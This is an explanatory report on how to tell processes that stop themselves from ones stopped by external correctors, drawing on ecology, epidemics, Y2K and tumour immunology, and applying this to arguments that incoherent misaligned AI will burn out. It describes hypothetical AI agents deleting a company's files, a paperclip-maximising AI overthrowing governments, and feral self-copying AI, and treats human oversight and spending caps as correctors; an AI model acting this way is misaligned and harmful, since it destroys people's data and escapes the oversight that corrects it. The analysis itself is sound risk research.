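# Self-limitation and external correction: what stops runaway processes, and what this means for incoherent AI

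## What is the difference between a process that stops itself and one that is stopped?

A process is self-limiting when its own working slows or stops it, with no separate system acting against it. A campfire that goes out once it has burned its wood limits itself. A house fire is usually put out by a fire crew while the house still holds plenty to burn. In both cases the flames rise, peak and die down, so a record of their height over time would not show which fire a crew had put out.

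Researchers in medicine, ecology, economics and criminology all encounter this difference, because tumours, animal populations, bank panics and crime waves often grow fast and then subside. It also matters in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to fail erratically, with no consistent aim, and find this less alarming than an AI that works steadily towards a harmful goal. Their view depends partly on whether erratic failures end by themselves or because people step in.

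### Brakes, exhaustion and correctors

Self-limitation has two forms. An *internal brake* is a part of the process that halts it. For example, a damaged cell can switch on a programme that ends its own division, so a line of faulty cells stops growing before it runs short of resources. *Exhaustion* stops a process when it has used up what it needs to continue. A campfire ends this way, and so does an epidemic that runs out of people who can still catch the disease.

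An *external corrector* is a separate system that responds to a process and acts to reduce it, such as the fire crew or a safety team that withdraws a faulty AI model. Rain that puts out a forest fire is not a corrector, because it would have fallen anyway. Krebs's *Population dynamics of large and small mammals* describes a similar case in the Canadian Arctic, where freezing rain in some autumns puts the food plants of Peary caribou out of reach and the animals starve. The ice shrinks the herd, but it is neither self-limitation nor correction, because the size of the herd does not affect how much ice forms.

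A model from ecology shows how a brake and exhaustion can operate in the same process. Caughley and Krebs (1983), in *Are big mammals simply little mammals writ large?*, described a herd of H plant-eaters living on vegetation of density V with the equation

dH/dt = H × [ c·V/(V + D) − a − b·H ]

The bracket gives the growth rate per animal. The constant a is the rate at which the herd would shrink with nothing to eat. The fraction is the gain from eating, which approaches its maximum, c, when food is plentiful and falls towards zero as food runs out. D is the density of vegetation at which the gain is half its maximum. The last term, b·H, is an internal brake that slows growth as the herd becomes denser, even when food remains, because crowded animals breed less or move away.

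Setting b to zero removes the herd's self-limitation. The herd then grows until it has grazed the vegetation so low that the gain from eating only just offsets a, and growth stops through exhaustion of its food supply. Depending on the other constants, the herd either settles near that point or repeatedly booms and crashes. Wolves would add a further loss to the equation that depends on the number of wolves.

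Several of these limits can apply to one population at once. In Caughley and Krebs's account, the brake acts in addition to the food limit and takes effect before the population is dense enough for hunger to halt its growth. An observer of such a herd would see only the brake at work and might never learn where the food limit lay.

Ecologists classify the causes differently. They call regulation "intrinsic" when a mechanism built into the population slows its growth, and "extrinsic" when the cause is predators, disease or a shortage of food. That grouping suits the question of whether animals have evolved restraint, but the question here is whether anything has to intervene, and a herd that depletes its own food supply stops growing without intervention. Food shortage therefore counts here as exhaustion, a form of self-limitation. Predators still count as external correctors, as do diseases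 that spread faster as a population becomes denser.

### Where the boundary lies

All of these definitions rely on the word "separate", and whether two things are separate depends on where we draw the boundary around the process. The Open University's *The language of systems* defines a boundary as the place where a system ends and its environment begins, but we can't tell from this definition where to put it. In *Thinking in Systems*, the systems scientist Meadows held that no single boundary is the legitimate one, that people have to invent boundaries to think at all, and that the right one depends on their question.

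Whether a process stops itself or is stopped can depend on what we count as part of it. When an immune system destroys a small tumour, it is external to the tumour but internal to the patient. A family doctor may say that the body healed itself, and a cancer biologist may say that immune cells killed the tumour. Both are right, because the doctor is describing the patient and the biologist is describing the tumour. Bank panics raise the same difficulty. Depositors' fear is internal to a panic, which consists of frightened people withdrawing their money and frightening others by doing so. A central bank that lends to the troubled bank is external to the panic. But if the process under study is the whole financial system, the central bank is part of it, and the rescue looks like self-limitation.

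Almost any stopped process can look self-limiting if the system's boundary is drawn wide enough to include whatever stopped it. This is harmless as long as the conclusion is applied only to that wider system. It becomes an error when someone observes that patients' bodies usually control small tumours, concludes that small tumours usually stop by themselves, and then applies this to a patient whose immune system has failed.

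As a working rule, a process stops itself if it would still stop in a place without the suspected corrector. Anything that would move with the process is internal to it, and anything that would stay behind is external. The campfire would still go out in a valley with no fire station, but the house fire would keep burning and might spread to the house next door. This report uses "removal tests" to mean experiments and historical accidents that take a corrector away, which show whether the process stops without it.

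Two caribou populations in Ontario allow a rough comparison of life with and without predators. One lives on the Slate Islands in Lake Superior, out of reach of predators. The other lives on the nearby mainland, in Pukaskwa National Park, among wolves, bears and lynx, the predators that Krebs holds responsible for the caribou's decline in southern Canada. The island caribou live at about 100 times the density of the mainland herd, which shrank by about 6% a year between 1987 and 2007. The two places may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment, but small differences in habitat can't easily explain a hundredfold gap.

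The island herd has not grown without limit either. Krebs presumes that food limits it, although no one had studied the food supply in either place. A caribou herd would therefore still stop growing without predators, but at something like a hundred times the density. The rule needs a second question, about how large the process grows before it stops.

Meadows described growing things as surrounded by "layers of limits", so that growth freed from one limit continues until it meets the next. In her example, a young company's salespeople win more orders than its factory can fill. The managers expand the factory and run short of skilled workers, then train workers and find that the order-keeping system clogs. She also pointed out that no physical thing can grow forever in a finite environment. If she is right, saying that a destructive process will stop someday tells us little unless we also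 know at what size it will stop and which limit will stop it.

A brake that is part of the process should stop it at a similar size wherever it occurs. If the process stops only when it runs out of fuel, its size depends on how much fuel is available, so a fire that burns out harmlessly in a fireplace could burn down a whole forest if it started in one.

### The argument from burn-out

*Coherent misalignment* is an AI's consistent pursuit of a goal its developers did not intend. In a blog post, the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) repeats the standard example of an AI that a company instructs to maximise paperclip production and that overthrows governments to make more paperclips. *Incoherent AI* is an AI whose harmful actions vary from case to case and do not serve one consistent goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that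 intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down.

Many people find the second picture less frightening, and one line of reasoning behind that reaction runs as follows:

1. An incoherent AI pursues no lasting goal.
2. Destructive processes without goals usually burn out.
3. So the harm from incoherent AI will usually stay limited.

"Limited" here means short of a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, so even a reactor meltdown would count as limited.

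This version of the argument is a reconstruction, and its steps are not equally well established. Step 1 is nearly true by definition. The substantive claim behind it is that advanced AI will fail incoherently. Sohl-Dickstein considers incoherence the more likely kind of misalignment in practice, and Hägele and colleagues reach a similar view by measuring how much models' errors vary between attempts.

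Others hold similar views. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry says that current systems have only narrow targets tied to a context, not unified drives like those evolution gave animals. This supports step 1 less than it may seem to, because a system can pursue a narrow target quite consistently. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes systems that tend to bring about some outcome without taking every opportunity to do so, and imagines a future in which many such systems exist and "they don't pose much of a problem". Grace presents this as a possible gap in the case for AI catastrophe, not as a prediction.

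Step 3 also has defenders. Sohl-Dickstein associates coherent misalignment with existential risk, and incoherence with risks closer to industrial accidents or misinformation. Hägele and colleagues also compare incoherence to industrial accidents.

Step 2 is the reconstructed part, since none of these sources argues that incoherent AI will burn out. But the reasoning needs a step like it, because the absence of a goal does not by itself keep damage small, as forest fires and plagues show.

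Boudry comes closest to stating this comparison in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which doubts that runaway AI would end the world because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. Boudry is writing about AI that has "gone feral", meaning that it copies itself and evolves with no human controlling its reproduction. Natural selection would favour the copies that were best at persisting, so these systems would be a poor match for the incoherent AI of step 1. Anyone who applies the comparison to incoherent AI has to argue that it still holds there.

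A more basic difficulty is that "burn out" can mean two things. It can mean that a destructive process stops itself, through an internal brake or exhaustion. It can also mean only that such processes ended where people observed them, and in many of those cases an external corrector was present.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives both kinds of reason. Carlsmith writes that an AI that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but the power it already has limits that harm. This is close to exhaustion, because the system runs out of things within its reach. Carlsmith adds that such an AI will not fight to keep its power when humans try to stop it, so it is hard to see why they would fail to "notice, contain, and correct the problem" in time. Here the humans are an external corrector, and the AI's lack of resistance only makes their work easier.

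Carlsmith is reassured by the absence of power-seeking, so his point also applies to coherent AI systems that don't seek power. One of his examples is a system running an electrical grid that, in certain storms, supplies one town and cuts off another. It fails the same way each time, but it poses no threat to humanity's future because it does not try to gain or keep power.

Boudry's essay also mixes self-limitation with external correction. Besides parasites and predators, Boudry points to computer viruses, which have caused no truly catastrophic outcome in decades because defenders keep updating their protections. He expects that people will need well-behaved AIs to hunt down the feral ones, which would also be external correction. Sohl-Dickstein's remark that incoherence will be "obvious at every stage of development" is relevant to correction too, since an obvious fault does less damage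 only if somebody sees it and acts. Industrial accidents are not a simple case of self-limitation either, because factories have alarms, emergency crews and inspectors, and the record of how bad accidents get already reflects the effect of these safeguards.

Suppose that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, begins deleting a company's files for no consistent reason. After a few minutes, it might lose track of what it was doing and turn to something harmless. The process would then have stopped itself, because the agent's own incoherence ended the deletion, and that incoherence would be present wherever the agent ran. This is probably the best case for the view that incoherent AI limits itself, but the agent could also move on to a new kind of damage, and its change of course would not restore the deleted files.

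The agent might instead stop through exhaustion, after deleting everything it could reach. The loss would depend on whether it had access to one folder or to a hospital's records. Or an engineer might notice and revoke its access. A spending cap on the company's account could also halt the agent. The cap works automatically, but it counts as external because it belongs to the account and wouldn't limit the same agent on an account without one.

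Self-limitation would keep the harm from an incoherent AI limited wherever it is deployed, while exhaustion would do so only if the AI can reach little of value. If engineers, spending caps and defenders stop the AI, the harm stays limited only in places that have them, and only when they catch the failure before the damage is large.

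## Why do the two look alike, and how can they be told apart?

A process that limits itself and one that an external corrector restrains can follow exactly the same growth curve, because their simplest mathematical models reduce to the same equation.

### Two mechanisms, one curve

Ecologists often describe self-limited growth with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of the process, such as the number of cells in a culture, r is its growth rate while it is small, and K is its ceiling. The bracket starts close to one, which makes early growth nearly exponential, and falls to zero as N approaches K.

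Now take a process with no ceiling of its own, and a corrector whose strength rises at once with N. Each cell then faces a risk of removal of bN per day, so N cells together suffer a loss of bN × N:

dN/dt = rN − bN²

Multiplying out the logistic equation gives rN − (r/K)N², which equals the second process's rN − bN² when K = r/b. The apparent ceiling in the second process is the size at which removal catches up with growth.

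Suppose r is 0.5 a day and b is 0.0005. Starting from 10 cells, both processes reach about 110 cells after five days and 600 after ten, and both level off at 1,000. If the corrector then disappears, the self-limiting process stays at 1,000, while the externally corrected one grows by 65% a day and reaches about 1.1 million in 14 days.

A process can also have its own ceiling far above the level where the corrector holds it. With a ceiling of 20,000 and a corrector with b = 0.000475, the process's own brake contributes 0.5/20,000, or 0.000025. The two effects again add up to 0.0005, so the process again levels off at 1,000. It climbs towards 20,000 only if the corrector is removed.

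| Days after the corrector goes | Own ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling | Own ceiling of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 33,000 | 12,700 |
| 14 | 1,000 | 1,100,000 | 19,700 |

The last column is probably the most realistic, and the predator-free caribou of the Slate Islands seem to fit it. Real correctors also take time to respond, and the delay can make a process overshoot before it settles.

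Random fluctuations in a population can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same average growth curve. *Inferring Density-Dependent Population Dynamics Mechanisms through Rate Disambiguation for Logistic Birth-Death Processes* (Huynh, Scott and Thomas, 2022) models cell populations in which crowding either reduces divisions or increases deaths. The average change over a short interval depends on births minus deaths, which is the same in both cases, but the variance depends on births plus deaths, which differs. A culture of 1,000 cells in which none divides or dies does not fluctuate. If 500 cells divide and 500 die each day, the count typically shifts by about ten cells within a tenth of a day. With enough repeated measurements, a researcher can solve for both rates, as Huynh and colleagues did with simulated data.

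This method separates births from deaths, but a change in either can have an internal or external cause. Crowded animals that fight one another raise their own death rate. A drug such as chloramphenicol comes from outside, yet it lowers the birth rate of bacteria by stopping them from dividing. A high death rate among the cells is a reason to look for an outside cause, but the cells themselves may be responsible.

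### Evidence beyond the curve

A removal test gives the most direct evidence. In the example above, the process with a ceiling of 1,000 would stand out within a day, because the other two would already have passed 1,590. Those two take longer to tell apart. After one day they stand at about 1,650 and 1,600, and the ceiling of 20,000 noticeably slows growth only later. A short removal test can therefore show that a corrector matters, but it may not show how large the process would become without it.

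Deliberately removing a corrector is often too dangerous. No city will disband its fire brigade to find out how far a fire would spread, so researchers look for historical events that happened to remove a corrector. But whatever removed the corrector may also have changed the process. A war that scatters a police force also leaves people poorer and better armed, and any of these changes could cause a later rise in crime.

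Another approach is to move the process somewhere the external corrector is absent. For example, a company could run a copy of a file-deleting AI agent in an isolated test environment, with no spending cap and no engineer to interrupt it. This environment would need to contain as much for the agent to damage as the real one does, or the agent might stop only because it had run out of files.

Comparing neighbouring places across a border can help tell self-limitation from external correction without moving anything, if the places are alike except in their correctors. Timing also helps, because a corrector that arrived after a process had begun to slow can't have started the slowdown.

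All of these are better than checking whether processes are smaller where correctors are stronger. Correctors respond to what they correct, so they are usually most active where the trouble is worst. Cities with many fires employ many firefighters, and a naive comparison would make firefighters look like a cause of fires. The comparison can also make correctors look more effective than they are, when the danger that prompts the correction also slows the process in some other way.

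The second bias appeared in American data from the spring of 2020, when shops emptied as COVID-19 spread. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile phone records from 2.25 million businesses to estimate how much of the drop in visits came from stay-at-home orders and how much from fear of infection. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the middle of April.

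In a simple regression, an order appeared to cut visits by roughly half. But deaths from the virus were both frightening shoppers and prompting governments to issue orders. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same commuting area in the same week, on opposite sides of a legal border. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under an order while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not. Visits collapsed on both sides of such borders, and the estimated effect of an order shrank to about 7%.

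The timing supported the same conclusion, since visits had dropped considerably before most orders took effect. The effect of repeal did too, since visits rose by only about 5% when governments repealed orders, after falling by about 8% when they imposed them. A border comparison would miss any effect that crossed the border, such as Iowans being frightened by an order in Illinois. Goolsbee and Syverson did check whether shoppers were travelling further to escape the rules, and found no sign of it. Because several kinds of evidence agree, it is hard to believe that legal orders caused most of the fall in visits.

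### How a removal test can mislead

Removing one corrector may change nothing because another takes over its work. Suppose two correctors each supply half of b in the earlier example. If one disappears and the other doesn't change, the process settles at 2,000 instead of 1,000. If the other expands to compensate, as one predator may do when another is gone, the process stays at 1,000 and appears to limit itself. A researcher can guard against this mistake by removing both correctors or by checking whether the remaining one expands.

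Removal of the corrector may also be incomplete. An experiment that removes 90% of it leaves b at 0.00005, and the process without a ceiling then levels off at 10,000. An observer could easily mistake this for the process's natural limit, but any remnant of the corrector will produce a plateau at some level.

Removing only part of the corrector is an especially poor way to find out how far a process would grow without it. With half the corrector gone, the process without a ceiling settles at 2,000, and the one with a ceiling of 20,000 settles at about 1,900. Few measurements outside a laboratory could distinguish the two, even though with no corrector the first would keep growing and the second would stop at 20,000.

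When a corrector acts before any damage occurs, there is no curve to study. People may then conclude that the danger was never serious, a mistake known as the *preparedness paradox*. For example, a Florida bank panic of 1929 is little remembered because the Federal Reserve cut it short. The usual modern example is the Y2K bug. Programmers in the 1970s and 1980s had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate anything that depended on the date. Organisations spent more than $100 billion on the problem in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide, according to Scientific American, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

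Many of the people who worked on Y2K believe their work prevented a disaster. John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's Y2K council, testified that he knew of nobody working on the problem who thought otherwise, according to a later account in Newsday. In *Separating Hype from Reality*, Winter quotes the programmer David Eddy, who would bet that most people outside the trade think Y2K was a hoax. Programmers had a motive to believe their work was worthwhile, but they had also seen the faults.

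The sceptics' case rests on more than the absence of disaster, because the schools, businesses and countries that did little to prepare for Y2K also came to little harm. The economist Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that he predicted this during 1999. Freakonomics' *Was the Y2K threat real, imagined, or invented?* makes the same point by asking whether every small business and poor country had really caught every bug. This is the logic of a removal test, since these places had gone without the corrector.

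Countries that prepared little for the millennium bug still received some repairs, because software companies distributed them worldwide. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, in The Conversation, argues that the prepared thereby protected the unprepared, including South Korea and Russia. The experience of a Russian firm running repaired American software therefore doesn't show what would have happened without repairs.

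This reply works for ready-made software that many organisations bought, but not for programs an organisation had written for itself. If unprepared organisations with their own date-dependent programs were also unharmed, that would support the sceptics. Nobody seems to have collected the evidence carefully. Quiggin notes that almost no serious peer-reviewed research examined how bad the problem was or what the alternatives would have cost.

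The two sides disagree less than the word "hoax" suggests. Quiggin accepts that repairs were worthwhile in large organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates. He objects to the rest of the effort, which extended to checking microwave ovens. A software engineer commenting on his essay describes finding faults in the kind of laboratory systems that handled tests for millions of patients in Queensland. Governments could have learned more by leaving a sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and recording what broke.

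### Two forecasts read from a curve

In 1840 the statistician William Farr proposed that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly bell-shaped curve. In March 1990, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California applied this rule to AIDS in the United States. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) reports that annual cases had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987, and that Bregman and Langmuir projected a peak of 21,978 in 1988, a decline to 921 in 1995, and a total of about 200,000 cases.

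On a bell-shaped curve, the factor by which cases grow from one year to the next is itself multiplied by a constant each year. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) gives that constant as 0.8647. The forecast has cases growing by a factor of 1.137 between 1987 and 1988. Multiplying by 0.8647 gives 0.983 for the next year, which means a slight decline, then 0.850 for the year after, and 0.411 by 1995. Because the constant is less than one, the growth factor must eventually fall below one too. The predicted decline therefore followed from the assumed shape of the curve, and the calculation used no information about how HIV spreads or how many people carried it.

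The *Journal of the American Medical Association* printed the forecast alongside two critical editorials, and its editor said that only time would tell. Less than two years later, at the end of 1991, the reported total was 206,392 cases, according to *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By the end of October 1995 it was 501,310, according to CDC's *First 500,000 AIDS Cases* (1995). CDC widened its definition of AIDS in late 1987 and again in 1993, which makes the later total look somewhat worse for the forecast, but the count had passed 200,000 before the second change.

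Better evidence was available in 1990. Nishiura points to a late-1980s survey that estimated the number of people infected with HIV at five times the forecast total of AIDS cases. Symptoms take 8 to 11 years on average to appear, so most of those people had yet to fall ill. We can also check a claim of burn-out by measuring how much remains to sustain the process, without removing any external correction.

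AIDS diagnoses peaked at about 78,000 in 1992, according to CDC's *Epidemiology of HIV/AIDS*, while the formula gives about 8,600 for that year. Diagnoses then fell by 47% by 1998, while prevention and treatment were improving, and levelled off at around 40,000 a year. Someone who saw only the curve might take the fall for burn-out, but doctors were by then giving patients drugs that slowed the progression from HIV infection to AIDS.

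Ben-Israel (2020) made a similar forecast about COVID-19. *The end of exponential growth* argued that new cases peak in the sixth week and decline from the eighth in every country, whatever its government does. Ben-Israel, a mathematician who chaired Israel's National Council for Research and Development, expected the virus to nearly disappear after 70 days. Asked for the cause, he said "I have no explanation" and suggested that the climate or a natural lifespan of the virus might be responsible (The Times of Israel, *Top Israeli prof claims simple stats show virus plays itself out*, 2020). He nevertheless recommended lifting the lockdown within days, though he wanted to keep other correctors (masks, testing and a ban on mass gatherings).

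Gabi Barbash, a hospital director and former head of Israel's health ministry, replied on television that many more people would have died without the measures, and that the country would be living with the virus for another year. Later events in Israel supported his view. The government lifted most restrictions, and new cases stayed at 20 to 40 a day through most of May. They then passed 1,000 a day by the end of June and 2,000 on 22 July (Last 2020, *The first wave of COVID-19 in Israel*). By mid-September they had reached 4,000 to 6,000 a day, compared with 500 to 700 at the peak of the first wave (*Health and socio-demographic implications of the Covid-19 second pandemic wave in Israel*). More testing can't account for all of this rise, because total deaths also rose, from under 300 in early June to nearly 1,200. On 13 September Israel became the first country to announce a second national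 lockdown (*COVID-19 Resurgence*).

Arithmetic could have ruled out exhaustion of susceptible people in April. When Ben-Israel wrote, Israel had 12,758 known cases among about nine million people, or 0.14% of the population. Even if true infections were ten times higher, nearly everyone could still catch the virus.

Epidemiologists measure the state of an epidemic by its effective reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. Cases grow while it is above one and shrink while it is below one. In a simple model it is the product of two quantities:

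R = (transmission rate ÷ rate at which infected people recover or die) × share of the population still susceptible

The case curve depends on the transmission rate multiplied by the share of people who are still susceptible. That share falls as people become infected, while lockdowns and private caution lower the transmission rate. A peak alone therefore does not show which of the two fell.

Ben-Israel's observation that countries with and without lockdowns had similar curves needs a better explanation than the one he gave. Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2020) found a similar pattern in a more careful analysis, *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19*. In every country and US state they studied, growth in daily deaths fell close to zero within 20 to 30 days of the 25th death. They warned that researchers who overlooked this pattern might give government orders too much credit.

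The decline need not have been burn-out, because people had their own reasons to avoid infection. Where a government issued no order, fear could have the same effect, just as one corrector can replace another in a removal test. The phone records that Goolsbee and Syverson examined are consistent with this. Americans stopped visiting shops whether or not the law required it, and they stayed away most where local deaths were high. Countries that avoided a lockdown were also a poor test of doing nothing. Taiwan and South Korea, two of Ben-Israel's examples, traced the contacts of infected people and quarantined them.

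In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted epidemic models to deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia during the first wave. One model kept the transmission rate constant, so only exhaustion of the supply of susceptible people could end the wave. Three others let transmission fall as deaths rose, and each fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places. The exhaustion model also underestimated how contagious the virus was. It overestimated how many people would catch it, because infections in that model could slow only after enough people had already been infected.

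A better fit to the curve does not show who lowered the transmission rate. Deaths led officials to issue orders and individuals to take more care on their own, and the models of Pant and colleagues do not separate the two effects. The border comparisons separate them for shopping, but not directly for infection.

Private caution is partly an internal limit on an epidemic and partly an external one. It is part of any epidemic in a human society, because people notice when their neighbours die. But it is separate from the virus's own spread and can lapse while most people remain susceptible, so it is more like an external corrector than like exhaustion. *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19* estimates that the reproduction number fell to around one after the first month and then stayed near there almost everywhere. Exhaustion should push it well below one, whereas people who relax when deaths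 fall and grow cautious when they rise could hold it near one for months. The models in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* produce long plateaus in this way, and cases or deaths can climb again if people tire of keeping their distance.

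## Do early tumours die out on their own, or does the immune system stop them?

Cells that acquire a cancer-causing mutation often enter *senescence* within days, a state in which they stay alive but permanently stop dividing. In some tissues, these cells later disappear. Experiments in mouse livers have shown that the cells stop dividing on their own but the immune system removes them, so the process is only partly self-limiting.

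Cells have an internal brake that can stop them dividing even in a culture dish, where there is no immune system. In 1997 Serrano and colleagues gave normal human and rodent cells in culture an overactive form of RAS, a gene that relays the signal to divide, and the cells stopped dividing. *Cellular senescence* (Klaver, Steeneken and colleagues, 2026) describes two proteins that help to apply this brake, p53 and p16. Disabling either one was enough to release rodent cells, but human cells kept the brake until both pathways had failed.

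### What happens to the stopped cells

Kang and colleagues (2011) followed such cells in living mice. They injected a mutant form of NRAS, a member of the same gene family, which some liver cells took up permanently. After six days, about 15% of liver cells contained the mutant protein, and the affected cells showed signs of senescence. *Registered report* (Raouf, Weston and colleagues, 2015), a plan for repeating the experiment, states that these cells disappeared within two months in normal mice. Clearance was much weaker in mice without a working adaptive immune system, the T cells and B cells that learn to recognise particular targets. It was also weaker in mice that lacked only CD4 T cells, which direct other immune cells.

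The immune system might have been attacking a foreign protein or reacting to the injection. To check this, Kang and colleagues also injected a version of the gene with a second mutation that stopped it from sending signals. Neither normal mice nor mice without CD4 T cells cleared the cells carrying this version. Clearance therefore depended on what the active gene did to the cell. Senescent cells release a mixture of molecules that attracts immune cells, so the internal brake also triggers the external correction.

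Kang and colleagues examined some livers again after seven months and found liver cancers in mice that had failed to clear the mutant cells. Someone who watched only the normal mice would have seen a small group of mutant cells that seemed to disappear on its own.

*Titration of RAS alters senescent state and influences tumour initiation* (Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely explanation for how cells in permanent arrest could give rise to a tumour. The study used the same liver model but varied how much mutant protein the cells made. Cells that made a lot became senescent, the immune system cleared them within about 12 to 30 days, and no tumours grew. Cells that made less attracted few immune cells and persisted, and 19 of 20 mice developed tumours within 300 days. Even after a single type of injection, cells in the same liver made widely varying amounts of the protein. A population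 that appears to have stopped dividing may therefore include some cells whose growth is only weakly restrained.

Chan and colleagues then repeated the long experiment in mice without adaptive immunity. If only immune clearance had protected the mice with high levels of the protein, removing it should have closed the gap between the groups. But the weakest version of the gene still produced tumours in the largest share of mice, so the internal brake must also have provided some protection. A strong fault triggered both the brake and the immune response, while a milder one largely avoided both and was more dangerous.

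The planned replication of Kang's experiment was never finished. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that many of the injected livers contained almost no cells with the mutant protein. The injection may have failed, the staining may have missed the cells, or the cells may already have gone. With so few mutant cells to follow, the attempt neither confirms nor refutes the original result. Work by Chan and colleagues supports the finding that normal mice clear these cells, but it is not fully independent, because Lars Zender, whose laboratory ran the original experiment, co-wrote it.

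Raouf and colleagues mention two groups that got different results. One used a similar injection and found no signs of senescence, and the other added further cancer genes and got aggressive tumours that the immune system did not clear. Clearance may also protect the liver for a different reason. *Clearance of senescent hepatocytes in a neoplastic-prone microenvironment* argues that senescent cells can contribute to cancer without becoming cancerous themselves, because the molecules they release can push damaged neighbours towards it. In that study, replacing senescent liver cells with healthy ones delayed tumours. If this is right, the process that stops one cell from dividing can promote cancer in others, and leaving the stopped cells in place is harmful even if none of them ever divides again.

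### Restoring the brake in grown tumours

Xue and colleagues (2007) studied the same two steps in tumours that had formed with p53 switched off. As *Restoring p53 in cancer* describes, they took embryonic liver cells with an overactive RAS gene, suppressed p53 with a genetic switch, and put the cells into mice, where they grew into invasive cancers. Turning p53 back on made the tumours regress completely, even if it stayed on for only four days. The tumour cells became senescent rather than killing themselves, and immune cells moved in. When the researchers blocked macrophages, neutrophils or natural killer cells, the tumours shrank more slowly. These three cell types belong to the innate immune system, which reacts to general signs of damage or infection.

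A later experiment separated self-limitation from external correction more cleanly. In *Senescence Rewires Microenvironment Sensing to Facilitate Antitumor Immunity*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2022) restored p53 in liver tumours in normal mice and in two strains with damaged immune systems. The tumours stopped growing in all the mice, but they then shrank over several weeks only in the normal ones. Restoring p53 was enough to hold a tumour at roughly the size it had reached, but eliminating it required an intact immune system.

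The experiments point to different immune cells. Kang's mice needed CD4 T cells. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, removing CD4 T cells or natural killer cells made no difference, while removing macrophages or CD8 T cells, which kill faulty cells directly, greatly impaired regression. Xue's tumours regressed completely in nude mice, a strain that lacks a thymus and therefore most T cells, whereas Chen's did not regress in such mice. The tumours came from different starting cells and carried different RAS genes, which may explain the different results. Even within the mouse liver, a finding about one type of immune cell in one tumour can't be assumed to hold for another tumour.

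### Tumours held in check

In the 1950s Burnet and Thomas proposed that the immune system routinely destroys new cancers. Nude mice, which have impaired immune systems, later misled researchers about this because they developed no more tumours than ordinary mice. *Lessons from Cancer Immunoediting in Cutaneous Melanoma* (Aris, Barrio and Mordoh, 2012) explains that nude mice still have natural killer cells and some T cells. From the 1990s, researchers bred mice that lacked specific parts of the immune system. Mice without interferon gamma, a protein that immune cells use as a signal, developed more tumours, and so did mice without perforin, which immune cells use to kill their targets.

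Koebel and colleagues (2007) tested whether the immune system can also hold back a cancer that it has failed to destroy. They gave normal mice low doses of a carcinogen, and some of the mice then carried hidden cancer cells for long periods without a growing tumour. They then used antibodies to remove CD4 and CD8 T cells and neutralise interferon gamma. Tumours soon appeared at the original injection site in half of the mice, according to *Different evasion strategies in multiple myeloma*.

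The late tumours could instead have appeared because the carcinogen was still turning healthy cells cancerous, or because the antibodies promoted cancer in some way unrelated to T cells. Koebel and colleagues therefore gave the same treatment to mice bred without T or B cells, which had no adaptive immune system for the antibodies to remove. Aris and colleagues report that the treatment had no effect. If new cancers had still been forming, late tumours should have appeared in these mice too.

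The small, stable lumps in the untreated mice contained slowly dividing abnormal cells. These cells grew into tumours when transplanted into mice with damaged immune systems, so they had been able to form tumours all along. The other half of the mice may have had no cancer cells left, or their cells may still have been able to limit their own growth.

Koebel's experiment supports a theory called *immunoediting*, which describes three phases in how the immune system and a tumour interact. In *elimination*, immune cells destroy abnormal cells before anyone can detect a tumour. In *equilibrium*, they keep the surviving abnormal cells from increasing in number but don't kill them all, sometimes for the rest of the animal's life. In *escape*, the tumour grows despite the immune system.

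The evidence for the three phases is uneven. *Recent Successes and Future Directions in Immunotherapy of Cutaneous Melanoma* notes that nobody has directly observed elimination in a living animal, so researchers infer it from the extra cancers that appear when immunity is missing. Papers also disagree about which part of the immune system maintains equilibrium. Calì, Molon and Viola (2017), in *Tuning cancer fate*, attribute it to the adaptive immune system alone. *Novel strategies for cancer immunotherapy* suggests that innate immunity may help, because tumours still undergo editing in mice without T and B cells.

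Tumours can escape the immune system through natural selection among their cells. T cells identify a faulty cell by the protein fragments it displays on its surface, so a cell that displays fewer is harder for them to find. Suppose a tumour has a million cells, 100 of which are invisible to T cells, and an immune attack kills 99.9% of the visible ones. About 1,000 visible cells survive, and the invisible share rises from 0.01% to 9%. A second attack leaves only one visible cell, so 99% of the survivors are invisible. The tumour has shrunk to about 100 cells, but the same attack will no longer work on them.

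Real tumours show the effects of this selection. Aris and colleagues report that tumours grown in mice with damaged immune systems provoke stronger immune reactions than similar tumours from normal mice, because the cells most visible to the immune system have not been removed. Natural killer cells provide some backup by attacking cells that lack the molecules used to display protein fragments. But Calì and colleagues describe cancer cells that evade this attack by taking these molecules from platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting, and displaying them on their own surface.

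### Organ transplants as a human removal test

Transplant patients take drugs that suppress the immune system so it does not reject the new organ. Aris and colleagues describe two patients who received kidneys from the same donor and both developed melanoma, a skin cancer. The donor had once had melanoma and apparently recovered. The kidneys probably carried melanoma cells that the donor's immune system had kept in check, and the transplant moved those cells into people whose immune systems were too suppressed to control them.

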